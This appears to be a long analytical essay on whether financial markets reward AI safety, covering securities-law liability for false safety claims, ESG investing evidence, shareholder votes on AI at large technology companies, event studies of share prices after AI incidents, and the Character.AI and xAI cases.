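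All of these cases were about capability, as was a class action that Apple's shareholders filed in June 2025. The shareholders accused the company of misleading them about how soon it could add advanced AI to its voice assistant, Siri. Claims about capability are fairly easy to prove false because it is possible to check, for example, whether the software or a person takes an order.

Safety claims are often too vague to support a lawsuit by investors. American courts generally hold that no reasonable investor relies on a company's vague praise of itself, which lawyers call puffery. In 2019, a federal appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of the health insurer Cigna, who had relied on its general statements about taking legal compliance seriously. Courts would probably treat "We are committed to safety" the same way, but not "We tested this model for 30 days before releasing it," because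 a court could find out whether that was true.

Anthropic writes on the cover of its prospectus that its trust "is intended to operate as" a body of independent trustees with expertise in AI safety and several other fields. None of the four trustees in October was known mainly for work on AI safety. If the company had written that the trustees were leading AI safety experts, a disappointed buyer could have argued that the statement was false, but it is much harder to disprove an intention.

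Greenwashing cases show that regulators can punish a false claim about responsible conduct if it is specific enough. DWS, a German fund manager, told investors that it built ESG research into its investment decisions. The SEC found that DWS had not properly followed its own policy, and the firm paid $19 million in 2023. Frankfurt prosecutors fined it €25 million in 2025, partly for calling itself a "leader" in ESG. An American court might well have dismissed that word as puffery, so an American AI company that calls itself a leader in safety may face more legal risk in Germany than at home.

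### Whether anyone has paid for a false safety claim

There seems to be no public case of a leading AI developer paying a penalty for misleading investors about its safety work, but companies in other industries have done so. After one of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018, the company told the public that the model was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, Boeing already knew that the plane's flight-control software posed a safety problem. A second aircraft crashed a few months later, and Boeing paid $200 million in 2022. Vale, a Brazilian mining company, paid $55.9 million in 2023 after the SEC accused it of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, one of which had collapsed and killed 270 people.

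Boeing's statement was about one product and conflicted with information the company had, even though it sounds like vague praise. An AI developer could be in the same position if it called a model safe after its own tests had found a serious danger.

The nearest AI case involves Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023, and Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. It admitted in 2024 to submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The false report concerned the safety of an AI system, but it went to a regulator rather than to investors. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed a suit by shareholders who accused Tesla of exaggerating the safety and abilities of its driver-assistance software.

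A California law that took effect in January 2026 was meant to make false safety claims easier to punish. It bans AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their most capable models. It also bans the largest developers from misrepresenting whether they follow their published safety policies. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much as one serious outside audit costs.

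Fines of this size can't deter a large company from exaggerating. If a false safety claim raised a company's value by $50 billion, as in the earlier example, even Boeing's $200 million fine would take back only 0.4% of the gain. Lawsuits under Section 11 could cost more, but they would help only people who bought shares in the offering. The 825 million shares in Anthropic's third amendment are about 5% of the company. If a false claim had inflated its value by the same amount, those buyers would have overpaid by about $2.4 billion, and nearly all of the remaining $47.6 billion would be in the value of shares that other people already owned.

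People who buy shares later can sue too, but they usually have to show that the company knew the truth or was reckless about it. The best evidence would be an internal document that is more worrying than what the company said publicly. A developer that carefully records its doubts therefore creates much more evidence that shareholders could later use against it than a developer that never looks for problems.

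## What ESG investing shows about paying for responsibility

Fines for false safety claims are small compared with what the claims might be worth, so investors who want careful AI companies may have to reward them directly. ESG investors have tried for decades to reward other kinds of responsibility, in two main ways. They can buy shares in companies they approve of and sell the rest, hoping to change what each company pays for capital. Or they can keep their shares and ask for changes through votes and meetings with managers.

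### Labels that move money

In March 2016, Morningstar began rating investment funds from one to five globes for the sustainability of the companies they held. In *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, Hartzmark and Sussman (2019) used the launch as a natural experiment. Morningstar calculated the globes from information that investors could already look up, so any reaction was to the label rather than to news about the companies. Investors withdrew more than $12 billion from the funds with the lowest rating and put more than $24 billion into those with the highest.

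Some of that money may have come from investors seeking higher returns. People in a related experiment expected funds with more globes to perform better, but Hartzmark and Sussman found no evidence that they did. *Sustainability or Performance Ratings and Managerial Incentives* found that fund managers at first bought highly rated shares to get more globes, but these purchases performed badly, and investors eventually stopped using the globes to choose funds.

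A simple AI safety label from a well-known rater could probably move billions of dollars too, at least for a while. But a fund usually buys shares from another investor, so the company receives none of that money directly. It benefits only if the extra demand raises its share price enough to make new capital cheaper.

### What a boycott costs a company

When some investors refuse to own a company's shares, others have to hold more of them, and they want a lower price in return. If the company's expected profits stay the same, a lower price means a higher expected return for those who buy at that price. That return is the company's cost of capital, and when it rises, some projects are no longer worth doing.

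In *The Price of Sin*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) found that pension funds and other institutions that face public scrutiny owned less of alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies than of comparable companies. From 1965 to 2006, these "sin stocks" also returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more than the comparable companies. A boycott could explain both findings, but in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, Blitz and Fabozzi (2017) found that the extra return disappeared after they allowed for how profitable the companies were and how cautiously they invested.

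For years green shares earned more than polluting, or "brown", ones, although in theory they should earn less. *Dissecting Green Returns* (Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2022) calculates that the greenest third of American shares beat the brownest third by a cumulative 174 percentage points between November 2012 and December 2020, and attributes this to an unexpected rise in concern about the climate. Suppose a share pays $5 a year forever and investors require a 10% return, so it costs $50. If they come to like the company more and accept 9%, the price rises to about $55.56. Existing owners gain 11% at once, but anyone who buys afterwards earns only 9% a year. After removing the effect of such surprises, the paper estimates that green shares had lower expected returns than brown ones.

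The same could happen to a careful AI company. Its shares might rise quickly while investors learn to value safety, then return less than its rivals' shares. Several years of high returns would therefore not prove that safe companies are better investments.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, argue that selling shares hardly changes the cost of capital. They show that the effect depends mainly on three quantities. For shares about as volatile as the whole market, a standard model gives

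rise in cost of capital ≈ m × d × (1 − ρ²) × s / (1 − s)

Here m is the extra return investors require for holding stocks instead of safe assets, d is the targeted companies' fraction of the stock market, and s is the fraction of investors' wealth held by those who join the boycott. The symbol ρ is the correlation between the targeted stocks and the rest of the market. When ρ is high, other investors can easily swap one for the other, so they need little additional return to buy what the boycotters sell.

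Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* put socially conscious investments at 2% of American stock market wealth. If those investors boycott half the market, stocks are expected to return 6 percentage points more than risk-free assets, and the boycotted stocks have a correlation of 0.9 with the rest, the boycotted companies' cost of capital rises by only about 0.012 percentage points. For an AI company that investors expect to be worth $2.5 trillion in ten years, a rise from 10% to 10.012% would cut its present value of $964 billion by about $1 billion. Boycotters would need to control nearly two-thirds of stock market wealth to raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point.

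Other economists think the effect is larger, and *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing* (Heeb, Kölbel and Weder, 2025) summarises several of their replies. Pedersen concludes that green investing probably has some effect, though far less than a well-designed carbon tax would. Gormsen, Huber and Oh found that green companies believe their cost of capital is substantially lower. Those beliefs could matter even if they are wrong, because managers use them to decide which projects to approve.

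The same three researchers surveyed 182 academic experts and 2,101 German retail investors about a typical green fund. Of the experts, 62% disagreed that investing €10,000 in it made a relevant contribution to cutting global emissions, while 76% of the retail investors agreed. The experts' median estimate was that the investment would offset 2% of one person's carbon footprint, and their most common answer was zero. The retail investors' median estimate was 10%. Learning the experts' views reduced the average fee retail investors would pay for the fund from 0.61% to 0.47%, but most still preferred it to an ordinary fund.

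### When expensive capital makes a company worse

A boycott could do harm even if it succeeded in raising polluters' cost of capital. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, measured how companies' environmental impact changed with their cost of capital. Green companies barely changed when capital became cheaper, but brown companies became considerably dirtier when it became more expensive. A polluter that is short of money has a reason to get quick cash from its existing plants instead of paying for cleaner ones.

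Hartzmark and Shue point out that a 1% change in a brown company's emissions matters more than a 100% change in a typical green company's. If a power company emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, cutting 1% saves 100,000 tonnes. A software company that emits 50,000 tonnes could save only half as much by eliminating all its emissions. Yet sustainable funds tend to reward percentage cuts and to exclude companies like this power company whether or not they improve.

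An AI safety fund could easily make the mistake of excluding every developer with a D or an F. A developer that improved from an F to a D would then gain nothing, although that improvement might prevent more harm than a further improvement by a top-graded developer. A developer short of money might also cut its safety testing first, since that saves cash immediately and an accident may never happen.

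But a polluter can keep running its existing plants, while an AI developer needs huge sums to train its next model. Expensive capital might therefore slow down both dangerous work and safety work. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger, so the carbon results are a reason to be careful with boycotts of AI companies, but they don't prove that boycotts would backfire.

### Paying the same for ten times the benefit

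*Do Investors Care about Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether investors would pay more for a larger benefit, whereas the evidence so far is about whether they favour responsible companies at all. The paper's question is close to whether markets would reward real safety work or only the marketing of it.

The researchers recruited experienced private investors from a Dutch shareholder association. Each chose between two €1,000 investments with the same past return and risk rating. One had no climate benefit, and the other saved either 0.5 or 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, depending on the investor's randomly assigned group. After each choice, the researchers changed the fees and asked again. After seven choices, they knew roughly the highest extra fee the investor would accept for the sustainable option.

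To give the choices real consequences, the researchers invested €1,000 for ten randomly selected participants and paid for the promised carbon savings when a participant's choices called for them. They drew the fee at random, so participants who overstated what they would pay could end up paying more than the investment was worth to them.

| What the better investment offered | Average extra fee investors would pay |
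|---|---|
| 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide saved | €42.49 |
| 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide saved | €48.78 |
| 0.5 percentage points more past return a year | €12.82 |
| 5 percentage points more past return a year | €121.22 |

The difference between the two carbon groups was small enough to be chance. The last two rows come from a separate group, which the researchers used to check that their method could detect a response. It did, since investors in that group paid almost ten times as much for ten times the financial advantage.

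Confusion about carbon doesn't seem to explain the result. Afterwards, 95% of the investors could state exactly how much their investment saved, and those offered 5 tonnes rated its contribution more highly than those offered half a tonne. On average, they thought saving a tonne cost about €99. At that price, half a tonne would cost €49, close to what investors paid for it, and 5 tonnes would cost €493, about ten times what they paid.

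Heeb and colleagues repeated the test with 125 wealthy people who specialised in impact investing, and they were just as insensitive to the amount of carbon saved. Another group of private investors saw the two sustainable options side by side and paid 28% more for the one that saved more carbon. When the researchers divided both carbon savings by ten, investors paid almost the same amounts as before. They were willing to pay for the best option available, regardless of how much carbon it saved. Investors also paid more when the choice made them feel better, and that feeling did not depend on how much carbon they saved.

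The main test used answers from only 196 people, mostly older men, so the exact amounts may not apply elsewhere. But a larger experiment had a similar result. In *Financing Climate Protection*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Eller and colleagues (2026) tested 1,219 German retail investors and found that a tenfold increase in impact raised what they would pay by about 20%.

### What a safety label would reward

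If investors pay about the same for a small benefit as for a large one, a company has little reason to provide more than the label requires. Suppose a "responsible AI" label adds $5 billion to a developer's market value, and the developer can earn it with $50 million of routine testing. Spending $1 billion on research into whether its models hide their intentions might do far more good, but it would earn the same label. A company that cared only about its market value would do only the routine testing, and its safety claim would still be true.

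Comparing companies would not fully solve this. If investors behave as they did in the side-by-side test, they might reward Anthropic for leading the AI Safety Index with a C+ almost as much as they would have rewarded an A.

A well-designed label can help, though. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues showed some investors the same carbon savings on a strict scale, where the better fund earned three green leaves out of five and the worse one earned one. Others saw a loose scale, where the funds earned five and three. Compared with when they read the figures as plain text, investors responded more to the difference in impact under the strict scale and less under the loose one. A safety rater who wants to encourage further work should therefore use a scale on which even the best company scores well below the maximum. But ESG raters often disagree about the same company, and an AI developer that dislikes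 a strict label can advertise a loose one.

These experiments tested private investors who were giving up some money for a public benefit. Professional investors valuing a company might behave more like the group that compared past returns. If they had a believable estimate of how much safety work reduced the chance of a ruinous accident, they would probably pay roughly in proportion to that reduction. They could then pay a proper price for the safety work that protects shareholders, but only a small, fixed premium for the work that protects everyone else.

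### Votes on AI at the largest technology companies

Investors who keep their shares can try to change a company. Berk and van Binsbergen prefer this to selling, because selling gives their votes to someone who probably cares less. One way to use those votes is a shareholder proposal, a request that a shareholder puts to a vote at the company's annual meeting. Even a proposal that wins a majority is usually only advice to the board.

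Shareholder proposals about AI won more support in 2024 than they have since. In February 2024, the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and publish any ethical guidelines it had. About 37.5% of votes were in favour. Average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

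| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on how well it prevents customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on the risks of using outside data unethically to train AI | 13.4% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on the risk of censorship by generative AI | 0.7% |
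| Amazon, 2026 | A report on how it will meet its climate goals despite AI's energy use | 18.4% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | The same climate report | 7.4% |
| Meta, 2026 | The same climate report | 6.9% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on the risks of using outside data unethically in AI | 12.3% |
| Meta, 2026 | The same data report | 10.2% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal responsibility for AI for the board's audit committee | 3.7% |
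| Amazon, 2026 | An AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% |

None of these proposals addressed whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe or whether it pursued the aims its developers intended. The votes are therefore weak evidence of how shareholders would respond to a well-written proposal on either subject.

The fall in average support is also weaker evidence of lost interest than it looks, because shareholders filed more AI proposals in 2026 than before, including some very unpopular ones that lowered the average. Support for the data proposal barely changed between 2025 and 2026, from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet.

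Founders' votes hide much of the support among other shareholders at those two companies. Glass Lewis reports that founders controlled 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, so no proposal could pass without them. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that support for giving every share one vote would rise from 31% to 96% if the shares that carry ten votes each were excluded. If the holders of those shares opposed the data proposal just as firmly, excluding them would raise its support from 12.3% to about 38%, which is respectable but not enough to pass.

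Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its votes are a better guide to what investors want. The human rights proposal followed reports that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's cloud services to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians. Microsoft's first review found no misuse, but a second, begun after the press reports, confirmed that there had been some. In June 2026, six months after the vote, the company published a summary. Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which campaigns for the proposal and so is not neutral, complains in *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) that the summary does not explain how Microsoft investigated or whether the data had helped the military choose targets. The vote may have encouraged Microsoft to publish the summary, but press coverage and employee protests were also putting pressure on the company.

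The proposal returns to the ballot on December 8, 2026. Its supporters hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, which is nearly four times what the previous year's group held but a tiny fraction of the company.

Companies have also found it easier to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve, and four still reached a vote. In 2026, after SEC staff had largely stopped reviewing such requests, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. In September 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing the federal rule that makes companies include shareholder proposals (SEC, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026). State law and each company's own rules would then determine whether it had to include them. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder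 proposal rights through 2027*, 2026).

### What the largest owners ask for

Large funds can also press companies in private meetings, where managers may listen even if the fund would lose a vote. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, owned about 1.5% of the world's listed shares in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). Its holdings are diversified across nearly 9,000 companies, so it would lose money if one company's AI damaged the rest of the economy.

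*Responsible artificial intelligence*, by Norges Bank Investment Management's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, and its head of governance, Carine Smith Ihenacho, sets out what the fund manager expects of companies. Boards should answer for how their companies develop and use AI, and have enough expertise to do so. Companies should be able to explain how they trained and tested their systems, and "how they align with human values and intent". Systems that could do especially severe harm need additional controls, and outsiders should verify and regularly audit both the systems and how the company manages their risks.

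These expectations cover more of what matters for AI safety than most of the shareholder proposals do. But the document sets no standard for a good audit and doesn't say that the fund will sell its shares or oppose directors if a company refuses an audit. A developer could meet most of the expectations with a competent board and a well-written policy. The fund does sometimes use its votes, and before Microsoft's 2025 meeting it announced that it would support the human rights proposal.

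### How AI safety differs from carbon

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whichever company emits it. Heeb and colleagues could therefore show that investors were paying about €81 per tonne in one group and €8 in the other. Alignment has no agreed unit of measurement. If a developer doubled its spending on alignment research, an investor couldn't tell whether its models had become twice as safe or no safer. She would find it even harder than a green investor to pay in proportion to the benefit, and researchers would struggle to show that her payment was out of proportion.

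Some parts of AI safety are easier to count, such as serious incidents or the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. But a developer could improve these figures without reducing the chance of a catastrophe, just as a power company could cut its office emissions without closing a coal plant. Even a good unit of measurement wouldn't guarantee that investors get good information. The SEC adopted rules in 2024 requiring companies to disclose climate risks and, in some cases, emissions, but proposed rescinding them in May 2026, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

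The comparison also fails because most of the ESG evidence comes from shares that were already trading, while the leading AI developers raised much of their money privately. An investor who refuses to join a private round withholds new money from the company, which can matter a lot if nobody else will invest. Most of the experts whom Heeb, Kölbel and Weder surveyed doubted that green funds did much good, but they saw more promise in financing green companies that struggled to raise money. A young safety-focused developer might fit that description, but Anthropic hardly does, since it had far more willing investors than it needed in 2026.

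Now that Anthropic has listed, its shareholders could in principle file a proposal about safety testing, though the founders have enough votes to defeat it. The current federal rule on shareholder proposals also requires at least a year of ownership, so people who bought shares in the November 2026 offering cannot use the rule until November 2027. By then the SEC may have abolished it.

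## How prices moved after incidents and safety news

Shareholders who dislike how a company handles AI safety can sell their shares without waiting for a shareholder vote. If enough sell after bad news, the price falls, and the size of the fall gives some idea of how much the news mattered to investors. But share prices move every day for many reasons, so researchers first have to estimate how the price would have moved without the news.

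### How an event study works

An event study measures how a share moved around a dated piece of news and subtracts the part that the market's movement explains. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return that day and M is the market's return. Beta (β) is how strongly the share usually moves with the market. Alpha (α), normally close to zero, is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from the share's earlier trading.

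Suppose an AI company worth $1.3 trillion has a beta of 1.2 and an alpha of zero. Its shares fall 3% on the day a newspaper reports that one of its models helped a criminal, while the market falls 0.5%. The market's fall accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the drop (1.2 × 0.5), so the abnormal return is −2.4%, or a loss of about $31 billion in market value.

A one-day abnormal fall of 2.4% could easily be chance rather than a reaction to the news. If the share's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 3%, it moves at least 2.4% up or down on about two days in five. Researchers usually want a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, which here means a one-day move of at least 5.9%.

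Averaging over many unrelated events cancels out much of the noise:

| Number of events | Smallest average move that stands out | Equivalent for a $1.3 trillion company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | $76 billion |
| 5 | 2.6% | $34 billion |
| 25 | 1.2% | $15 billion |
| 100 | 0.6% | $8 billion |
| 500 | 0.3% | $3 billion |

It is therefore hard to learn much from one accident. In the earlier example, a careful company was worth about 5% more than a careless one. Even if an accident convinced every investor that a company they had thought careful was careless, the fall in its share price might be too small to stand out. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days captures slower reactions but also adds more noise.

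The choice of benchmark can also distort the measured abnormal return. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of Intel, whose shares fell sharply in July 2020 after it announced delays to its next generation of chips. Shares in its rival AMD rose on the same news. This rise would have lifted an industry index that included AMD, making Intel's abnormal return look worse than it was.

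With an AI accident, the error would probably go the other way. If the accident made investors fear new rules for every AI developer, the responsible company's shares might fall 6% and an index of AI shares 3%. A researcher who used that index as the benchmark, with a beta of 1, would find an abnormal return of only −3% and miss half the fall. Johannesson and colleagues suggest checking the result with other benchmarks, such as an index without the affected rivals, or looking at prices in the minutes around the news.

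### Studies of AI incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues report that Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang found smaller share price reactions to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may already have lowered their valuation of the company. If a warning persuades them that there is a 20% chance of a $1 billion loss, they reduce the company's market value by $200 million, and the incident then removes the other $800 million. The event study measures only the $800 million drop, although the company loses $1 billion in total.

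Other explanations are possible. A company that warned its investors is harder to sue, so the same incident may cost it less. Large companies may also write longer warnings, and the loss from a given accident is a smaller fraction of their value. None of these explanations involves investors rewarding a company for preventing accidents.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger effect. In the five American financial companies it studied, AI incidents were followed by an average abnormal loss of 21.04%. A bank worth $100 billion would lose $21 billion at that rate, far more than most software failures could plausibly cost it.

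The 21% average loss covers only five companies, so one very large loss could account for most of it. For example, the average would be 21% if four of them lost 2% and the fifth lost 97%. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker operating cash flows than companies without them, so some of the five may have been in trouble for reasons unrelated to AI. For both reasons, the 21% figure is a poor estimate of what an accident would cost another company. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days, which is believable but tiny.

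### Companies with weak safeguards after ChatGPT

Investors can also become more worried about AI without any accident. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, treat the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as news that made people more aware of what AI could do and what could go wrong. They use companies' existing ESG ratings to measure how well each managed risks such as data leaks, and exclude technology companies to study businesses that use AI rather than build it.

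Over the next two weeks, the fifth of companies with the lowest ratings averaged an abnormal return of −2.9%, while the fifth with the highest gained about 1%. The difference was larger among companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most. Options that pay out after a very large fall in the share price also became relatively more expensive for poorly rated companies, but analysts' profit forecasts did not change differently for the two groups. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors were demanding a higher return for the risk of a disaster.

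Most of the penalty fell on the worst companies. The lowest-rated fifth did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth, but the differences among the better-rated companies were small. Ceccarelli and Wang had expected this, because in their model the chance of an accident is

p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

Here p₀ is the risk a company has without AI, z is how much AI it uses, s is the quality of its risk management from 0 to 1, and η sets how dangerous AI is for a badly run company. Raising s from 0 to 0.5 removes three-quarters of the risk from AI, and raising it to 1 removes the last quarter. If investors think this way about AI developers, they might punish a reckless one but pay little extra for one that is excellent rather than good.

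The evidence covers thousands of shares, but they all reacted to the same two weeks of news, so their price moves are not independent observations. If poorly rated companies were also more sensitive to interest rates, for example, news about interest rates could have produced part of the gap. ESG ratings are also a rough measure, because raters often disagree.

During 2023 and 2024, buying poorly rated companies with high AI exposure and betting against the well-rated ones earned about 55%. Most of that return probably came from something other than compensation for bearing AI risk, though Ceccarelli and Wang see it as consistent with such compensation. If the denominator in the survival formula is 10%, a 4% fall in price corresponds to a rise of only about 0.4 percentage points in the yearly return, which would add less than 1 percentage point over two years.

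Ceccarelli and Wang found a similar pattern after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. They treat the firing as bad news about AI safety and governance. Investors may have seen it that way at the time, although the later review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. Altman returned within days, so any test that covers more than a few days includes reactions to his return as well as to his firing.

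### Whether investors are paid for bearing AI risk

Some shares regularly do better or worse when newspapers write more about AI risk. If investors dislike that sensitivity, they should demand a higher return for holding those shares, even in months without a famous accident. Shen (2026) tested this in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* From 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025, Shen kept the 7,787 that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk.

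Software then sorted the articles' vocabulary into 18 topics. Shen kept the 14 that were about AI risk and compared the words in each with the seven kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Only four kinds matched closely enough to use: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse by malicious people, and social and environmental harm. For each of these, Shen calculated how much unexpected coverage there was each day and how sensitive each share was to it, then checked whether the most sensitive shares later earned more than the least sensitive ones.

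Only misinformation coverage was reliably linked to differences in returns. Shares that tended to rise most with unexpected misinformation coverage earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more (about 6% to 7% a year) than those at the other extreme, after adjustment for standard influences such as company size.

The misinformation measure comes from a single topic that is mainly about elections, government and AI regulation rather than false information. It peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and technology companies' voluntary safety promises. Shen therefore reads it as a measure of how clear AI policy is. On this reading, investors want a higher return for holding shares that do well when AI rules become clearer and badly when the rules become more uncertain.

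The evidence for this result is also mixed. It held in all 30 versions of one statistical test, but the comparison of high- and low-sensitivity shares met even a lenient standard of significance in only 24 of 75 versions. The sensitivity gap between the two extreme groups also shrank the following month to about 5% of the gap Shen had used to sort them, so much of the sorting probably reflected chance.

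Shen had no separate measure of AI safety news to test, so the study doesn't show that investors ignore safety risk. The catalogue has a category for AI systems that fail or behave dangerously, but none of the 14 topics matched it closely enough to receive any weight. The newspaper had covered the subject, and one of the articles Shen cites is headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction".

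Even a measure that worked might have missed much of the effect of safety risk on prices. Shen expected investors to earn no extra return for bearing the risk of technical failures, because these mostly hit one company at a time and investors can spread their money across many companies. But expected losses from accidents still lower the price a diversified investor will pay for a company, even though they don't raise the return she requires.

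### News about what AI can do

Studies of new capabilities have more events to examine, with clearer dates. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used records of purchases on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of AI models, to measure each company's exposure to AI, meaning how closely its shares moved with growth in AI use. When leading developers released a new model, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. After adjustment for standard influences on returns, the difference was 0.9%, and the evidence for it was fairly weak. Reactions to less advanced models were smaller.

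In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a powerful model that anyone could download. Zhao (2025) found that American companies with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to companies with low exposure, probably because cheaper models would save them money. Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI models run on, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

A new product can also hurt companies in other industries. Johannesson and colleagues note that shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after Anthropic introduced an AI tool for legal work in February 2026. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) applies event studies to announcements about what AI agents can do and finds that companies' shares reacted in different ways, though Gong calls this part of the work exploratory.

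*Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, by Keil, Martin and Schiereck, examined 526 AI announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024 and found an average abnormal return of −0.176% over three days. Investors may have doubted that the projects would pay for themselves.

A harmless mistake can sharply lower a company's market value if it makes the company look behind its rivals. In February 2023, Google's new chatbot, Bard, got a fact about a space telescope wrong in an advertisement, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Microsoft had just presented its own AI search engine, and investors were worried that Google was falling behind.

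These reactions don't prove that investors care more about capability than safety, because a new model can change the expected revenue of hundreds of companies at once, while most accidents so far have been small compared with the value of the company involved. The gap that Ceccarelli and Wang found was also larger than the gap around new models. But convincing price reactions are much easier to find for news about who will make money from AI than for news about safety.

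### Character.AI and xAI

Character.AI let people chat with invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. Investors led by Andreessen Horowitz valued it at $1 billion in March 2023. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Other families later sued. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in late 2025 and announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December, a buyer won the auction for its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, which still needed a court's approval.

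The bid for Character.AI is about 97% below the company's 2023 valuation, yet the investors who bought in at that valuation probably made money. In August 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders. The company used much of the money to buy out its investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. The boy died six months before that deal, and his mother sued two months after it. The later fall in value mostly hurt the remaining shareholders, who were reportedly mostly employees.

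The lawsuits can't explain the whole collapse, because Character.AI had also lost its founders, faced competition from much larger chatbots and then shut many of its youngest users out of its main product. The auction price covers a platform without the accounts and data of under-18s, and creditors normally get paid before shareholders, so the price isn't a valuation of the company.

xAI had a very different experience. From late December 2025, people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children, many of which spread on xAI's social network, X. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On January 6, 2026, in the middle of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion at a reported valuation of about $230 billion. Less than a month later came the merger with SpaceX, which valued xAI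 at $250 billion.

The price of the funding round is weak evidence that investors considered the scandal and decided it didn't matter. Newspapers had reported talks at about the same valuation in November, so the investors had probably agreed on the price before the scandal began. The merger price is even weaker evidence, because Musk controlled both companies. If the $230 billion did not include the new money, the merger price was just the old valuation plus the $20 billion xAI had just raised. The case shows only that the scandal did not stop the funding or the merger.

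### Which harms cost investors money

The way each company earned its money helps explain why Character.AI collapsed and xAI didn't. Long conversations with invented characters were Character.AI's main product, so making them safer for teenagers meant giving up part of the business. xAI could restrict Grok's image tools and still sell Grok's other features. The victims' suffering doesn't explain the difference, since both cases involved serious harm to children.

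Fines based on revenue also matter less to companies whose investors expect fast growth, because those companies are valued at a high multiple of their revenue. Britain, one of the countries that investigated the Grok images, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue under its online safety law. For xAI, with about $3.2 billion of run-rate revenue, the maximum fine would be about $320 million, or 0.13% of its $250 billion valuation. For a company valued at twice its revenue, a 10% fine would equal 5% of its value.

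Legal costs can matter less to investors when a company has a rich owner. After xAI's merger, its investors held shares in a company worth $1.25 trillion. A $5 billion legal bill would have been 2% of xAI's value but only 0.4% of the combined company's. Character.AI had no one to share its legal bills with after Google hired its founders.

Losing permission to operate can hurt a company much more than a fine. Cruise paid only a small fine after its robotaxi accident, but California also suspended its permits for driverless cars. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis about a year later. General Motors cited cost and growing competition, so the accident was probably not the only cause.

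Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and patterns are easy to find after the fact. Still, these cases suggest that investors lose most when an accident takes away customers or a licence that the company can't do without. An investor could use this to decide which safety claims to check first. At a company that sells mainly to banks, for example, she might worry more about a data leak that would lead regulators to ban its models than about offensive pictures. Neither company's accident was close to a catastrophe, so we can't learn much from these cases about how investors would react to one.

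### Whether good safety news raises prices

If investors reward safety work, a share price should rise when a company publishes a strong safety framework, passes an outside audit or sets up a good safety team. There seems to be no published event study of such announcements by AI developers. One reason is that Anthropic and OpenAI were private when they published their frameworks, so they had no daily share price to study.

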